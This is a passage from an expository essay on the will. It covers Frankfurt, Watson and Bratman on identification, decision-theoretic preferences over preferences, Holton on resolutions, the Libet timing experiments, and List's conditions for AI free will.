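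Frankfurt later conceded that his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", as Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" he compared such a commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures twice can stop without being arbitrary if she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. In the 1990s he proposed instead that a person identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no tendency to try to change it. Satisfaction isn't a further desire, so the regress doesn't start. But a severely depressed man may have no tendency to try to change anything about himself, and it would be odd to conclude that he identifies with all his desires.

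### Values and policies

Watson himself proposes that a person's values make up her own standpoint, whether her desires are first-order or higher-order. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees nothing good in doing this, not even a good that other considerations outweigh. Watson also contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One thinks sex is worth having but celibacy is worth more, so he regards abstaining as a loss. The other thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work and that he gives up nothing by abstaining.

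According to Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make for a good and defensible life. She acts unfreely when she is moved to do something other than what she judges best. A desire can seem high-minded without expressing a value. For example, someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may feel a strong aversion to it long after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married.

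Watson's account explains the unwilling addict without a regress, but it relies on the agent's idea of what is good. Watson admits that valuing something partly consists in wanting it, and that the two are hard to tell apart by behaviour. People can also fully stand behind doing something they think unwise. A woman who stays up until three to finish a novel may judge that she ought to sleep, yet not feel that an alien force is making her read. Watson accepted in a later paper that such cases are a problem for his account.

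Michael Bratman applied his account of intentions as parts of plans to this question. He proposed that a person is represented by a self-governing policy, which is a general intention about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. For example, a man might have a policy of giving his desire for revenge no weight when he deals with a former business partner. The policy lasts for years and coordinates many of his smaller plans, so it has a better claim to represent him than a passing desire about his desires. It also needn't follow from a judgement about what is best, so the woman with the novel could have a policy of treating her enjoyment as a reason. Since someone might keep a policy out of inertia, or have two that conflict, Bratman added that the person must be satisfied with it, in roughly Frankfurt's sense.

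Bratman's proposal is the most promising of the three for a definition, because it builds the person's standpoint out of intentions and doesn't need a separate notion of value. But it still requires a definition of intention, which is difficult to give, and an explanation of the phrase "treat as a reason".

All three philosophers rely on our sense of which desires are really a person's own, and this sense may not track anything about the structure of her mind. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. In a 2014 study by Knobe, George Newman and Paul Bloom, people read about a man who was attracted to other men but believed that acting on the attraction was wrong. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that the attraction was part of his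 true self. If people assign whichever desire they approve of to the true self, their verdict on Sandra is poor evidence for Frankfurt's hierarchy. The study doesn't count against second-order volitions themselves, which Sandra has whether or not they determine her true self.

### Preferences among preferences

Richard Jeffrey put Frankfurt's idea into decision theory in 1974. In his theory people rank propositions, and "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is a proposition like any other. If *S* is smoking, *A* is abstaining and ≻ means "is preferred to", a reluctant smoker has these two preferences:

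*S* ≻ *A*

(*A* ≻ *S*) ≻ (*S* ≻ *A*)

He prefers smoking, but he would prefer to prefer abstaining.

It isn't obvious that a rational person can prefer to smoke and also want to prefer abstaining. Suppose smoking is worth 10 to him and abstaining 6, counting all the consequences he cares about, including those for his health. If he always does what he prefers, preferring to smoke gets him 10 and preferring to abstain gets him 6, so by his own standards he should be glad that he prefers smoking. Wanting to prefer abstaining makes sense only if he also cares about what he prefers, apart from what it leads him to do. If being free of the craving is worth another 5 to him, preferring to abstain is worth 6 + 5 = 11. He will then smoke for as long as he has the craving, but he would get rid of the craving if he could.

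Amartya Sen reached a similar idea from ethics. The economist John Harsanyi had given each person both a personal and an ethical ranking of outcomes. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that this provides no basis for choosing when the two conflict. In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen proposed that people also rank the rankings themselves. Suppose a woman prefers steak to fish and fish to lentils. She might think it best to prefer lentils, then fish, then steak, and second best to prefer fish, then lentils, then steak. Her actual preferences may come near the bottom of the six possible rankings. Ranking all six gives more information than naming a single ideal, because it shows which partial improvements she would welcome.

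### Could a choice reveal such a ranking?

Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, shows why these rankings are so hard to observe. In his basic model a person cares only about what her choice expresses, and choosing *x* from a menu *M* is worth

*V*(*x*, *M*) = *v*(*x*) − *v*(*r*(*M*))

Here *v* measures how good each option is by the person's ideal ranking, and *r*(*M*) is a reference option that sets the standard for the menu *M*. If the menu never changes, the last term is constant, and she chooses exactly like someone who simply prefers outcomes with a higher *v*. Watching Jeffrey's smoker choose between smoking and abstaining therefore can't reveal a second-order preference.

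Changing the menu might do this. In Ji's example, a woman divides money between herself and a stranger. She expects to be selfish but would like to prefer being generous, so her expected ranking *u* is the amount she gets and her ideal ranking *v* is the amount the stranger gets. In one version of his model, the reference value of a menu is the highest *u* + *v* on it minus the highest *u*. The small menu has a fair option that gives each of them 5 and a selfish option that gives her 6 and the stranger 4. The large menu adds an option that gives each of them 7.

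| | Reference value | Fair (5, 5) | Selfish (6, 4) | Both gain (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small menu | 10 − 6 = 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | not available |
| Large menu | 14 − 7 = 7 | 5 − 7 = −2 | 4 − 7 = −3 | 7 − 7 = 0 |

The best she can do is 1 from the small menu and 0 from the large one. She can be proud of being fair when it costs her something, but taking 7 for each of them requires no sacrifice. She would therefore rather not have the option that makes them both richer. Someone who also cared about money would give up that option only if the extra money were small.

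Ordinary models of temptation can't explain this choice, because the discarded option is neither a temptation nor morally worse. But a first-order desire to feel proud would explain it just as well. Ji also concedes that the test can miss a second-order preference, since the chooser might keep the large menu only to avoid feeling responsible for wasting the stranger's money.

In another of his tests, someone who will receive a share of the money chooses who will divide it, after seeing how the candidates behaved in earlier games. This does reveal a preference about preferences, but the preferences in question are another person's and matter only as a means to money. Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, opens with a more familiar case, in which a wife is upset about the dishes but doesn't want to tell her husband to do them, because she thinks he should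 want to.

*Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that second-order preferences bear only on actions that change or maintain first-order ones. That suggests a more direct test. We could offer the smoker either a pill that ends his craving or a locked cabinet for his cigarettes. If all he wants is not to smoke, and both work equally well, he should choose the cheaper one. If he pays more for the pill, he seems to care about what he wants, although he may just find craving unpleasant. Repeating the test with a painless craving would rule out that explanation, but it might not be possible to arrange one. So choices can provide evidence of second-order preferences, but only if we make assumptions about what else the person cares about.

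### Resolutions

People also speak of strong and weak wills, using "will" in a different sense from Frankfurt's. Many philosophers took weakness of will to be acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Richard Holton argued in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that it is giving up a resolution too easily. He defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to withstand desires one expects to have later. On his account, a woman who thinks she ought not to eat meat, but has never resolved to stop, isn't weak-willed when she orders a steak. Another who resolves to swim in a freezing lake and backs out at the edge may well be, even if she never thought swimming was better than staying dry.

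The rival view is that the strongest desire always wins, so a smoker who holds out wants to quit more than they want to smoke. If the strongest desire is defined as the one a person acts on, no behaviour could conflict with this view. Watson remarks that strength in that sense explains nothing. To compare the two views, we need another measure of strength, such as how intensely people say they crave a cigarette.

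Holton thought that people keep resolutions largely by refusing to reconsider them. Temptation tends to change our judgement as well as our desires, so after a day without cigarettes a smoker may sincerely think that one would do no harm. If she reconsidered then, she would smoke. To test this, we could take smokers who report equally strong cravings and equally strong wishes to quit, and ask half of them to think through the reasons again at a difficult moment. If Holton is right, more of that half should give in. If only the strength of desires matters, being asked to do this should make no difference unless it changes those desires.

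A defender of the rival view could add to it a desire to keep one's resolutions. Holton replied that this fails to explain why resisting temptation takes effort. He drew on experiments that seemed to show that willpower tires like a muscle. In the best known, in 1998, people who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolate biscuits gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for those who could eat the biscuits. But when 23 laboratories tested for a similar effect in more than 2,000 people in 2016, they found almost none.

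Research on planning supports him better. In 2002 Sarah Milne and colleagues gave some students material designed to motivate them to exercise. It strengthened their stated intentions, but only 35 per cent exercised in the following week, compared with 38 per cent of students who didn't receive it. Among students who also wrote down when and where they would exercise, 91 per cent did. Settling on a definite plan evidently led students to exercise when extra motivation alone didn't. However, the plan may have worked by reminding them to exercise rather than by helping them resist temptation.

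### Timing the will

In 1983 the physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues tried to measure when the will to act begins. They asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards each person reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements.

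| Event | Approximate time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, if the person had planned ahead | 1,050 milliseconds |
| Readiness potential begins, if not | 550 milliseconds |
| Person first aware of wanting to move | 200 milliseconds |

Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act about 350 milliseconds before the person is aware of intending it. He thought the person could still consciously veto the movement before it began.

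Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different reading of the brain signal in 2012. In their model, activity *x* changes in each short interval Δ*t* by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise

where *I* is a weak, constant push towards moving and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. If *I* is 0.11 and *k* is 0.5, activity hovers around 0.11/0.5 = 0.22. If a movement requires it to reach 0.3, the person moves when random noise happens to carry it that far. Researchers see the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging backwards. This selects stretches in which activity happened to be rising, so the average climbs smoothly even though the brain decided nothing when the climb began. On this model, the brain commits itself only when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement.

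Schurger and colleagues tested the model by asking people to move as soon as they heard a click that interrupted them. As the model predicted, a build-up like the readiness potential preceded the fastest responses. People evidently reacted faster when their brain activity already happened to be high.

The philosopher Alfred Mele questioned what the participants were reporting. Libet had described the experience to them as wanting, and also as an urge, an intention or a decision. In *Effective Intentions* (2009), Mele argued that these are different things. A person can have an urge to flex now without having settled on flexing, so the activity at 550 milliseconds might belong to an urge, or to its causes, with the intention forming later. He pointed to another of Libet's experiments, in which people prepared to flex at a set time but had agreed in advance not to do it. A similar signal appeared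 and then faded. Since they never intended to flex, the signal alone can't show that someone has an intention. Mele also noted that people told to respond to a sound start moving in only about 230 milliseconds, which suggests that an intention to move now doesn't need half a second to take effect.

We therefore can't use Libet's timings to tell when the will begins until we define "will". If it means an urge to flex now, it may begin before the participant is aware of it. If it means being settled on flexing now, it may begin at about the time participants reported. If it includes the general intention to flex at some point, it began when they agreed to take part. In Frankfurt's sense, a participant's will might have been her desire to help the experimenter, which could have lasted all morning.

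In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. In some trials the choice could determine which charity got $1,000, while in others both got $500 whatever the person chose. A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the choices that could affect the donations. Choosing when to flex a wrist is also arbitrary, so Libet's results may not apply to decisions such as whether to quit smoking.

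### Three conditions for free will

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a definition in the form of necessary and sufficient conditions. A system has free will if and only if it meets all three:

- **Intentional agency:** it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action it could take.
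- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The conditions on agency and control both directly concern belief and desire. To test whether a state controls an action, we ask whether the system would still have acted without that state, and whether it would have acted the same way with it in slightly different circumstances. When List raises his arm to vote, his intention passes this test, but the exact pattern of neural firing doesn't, because a slightly different pattern would also have raised his arm.

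List connects the condition on alternatives to belief and desire, although the condition itself includes neither. When we explain someone's action by her desires, we assume that she had options and chose among them. He argues that a system described in terms of beliefs and desires can have options even if its physical parts are deterministic, because its beliefs and desires can be compatible with several actions when its exact physical state allows only one.

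List counts a system as meeting the conditions when viewing it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. This excludes thermostats and simple chess computers, which we can describe adequately as mechanisms. Some more complex AI systems could pass, and List does not require consciousness. Unlike Dennett in some of his writings, he treats success in explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. That avoids making free will depend on the observer, but the definition then needs an independent account of desire. List's own account, that a desire represents a target state "to be achieved", relies on the idea of a goal.

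In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari object that List confuses working autonomously with the free will that makes someone responsible. List can partly answer this, because he says responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. He thinks other animals largely lack that capacity, even if great apes have free will.

The unwilling addict is harder for List's definition to handle. List says that people who act from compulsion fail at least one of the conditions. But the addict's craving makes the difference to whether he takes the drug, so he seems to have causal control. We also explain his actions by his desires, as when he sells his watch to pay for heroin, and by List's argument that means he has alternatives. He therefore appears to have free will on this definition, although he is Frankfurt's standard example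 of someone who lacks it. To exclude him, List would have to say which of a person's desires must be in control, which is the question that second-order volitions, values and self-governing policies were meant to answer.
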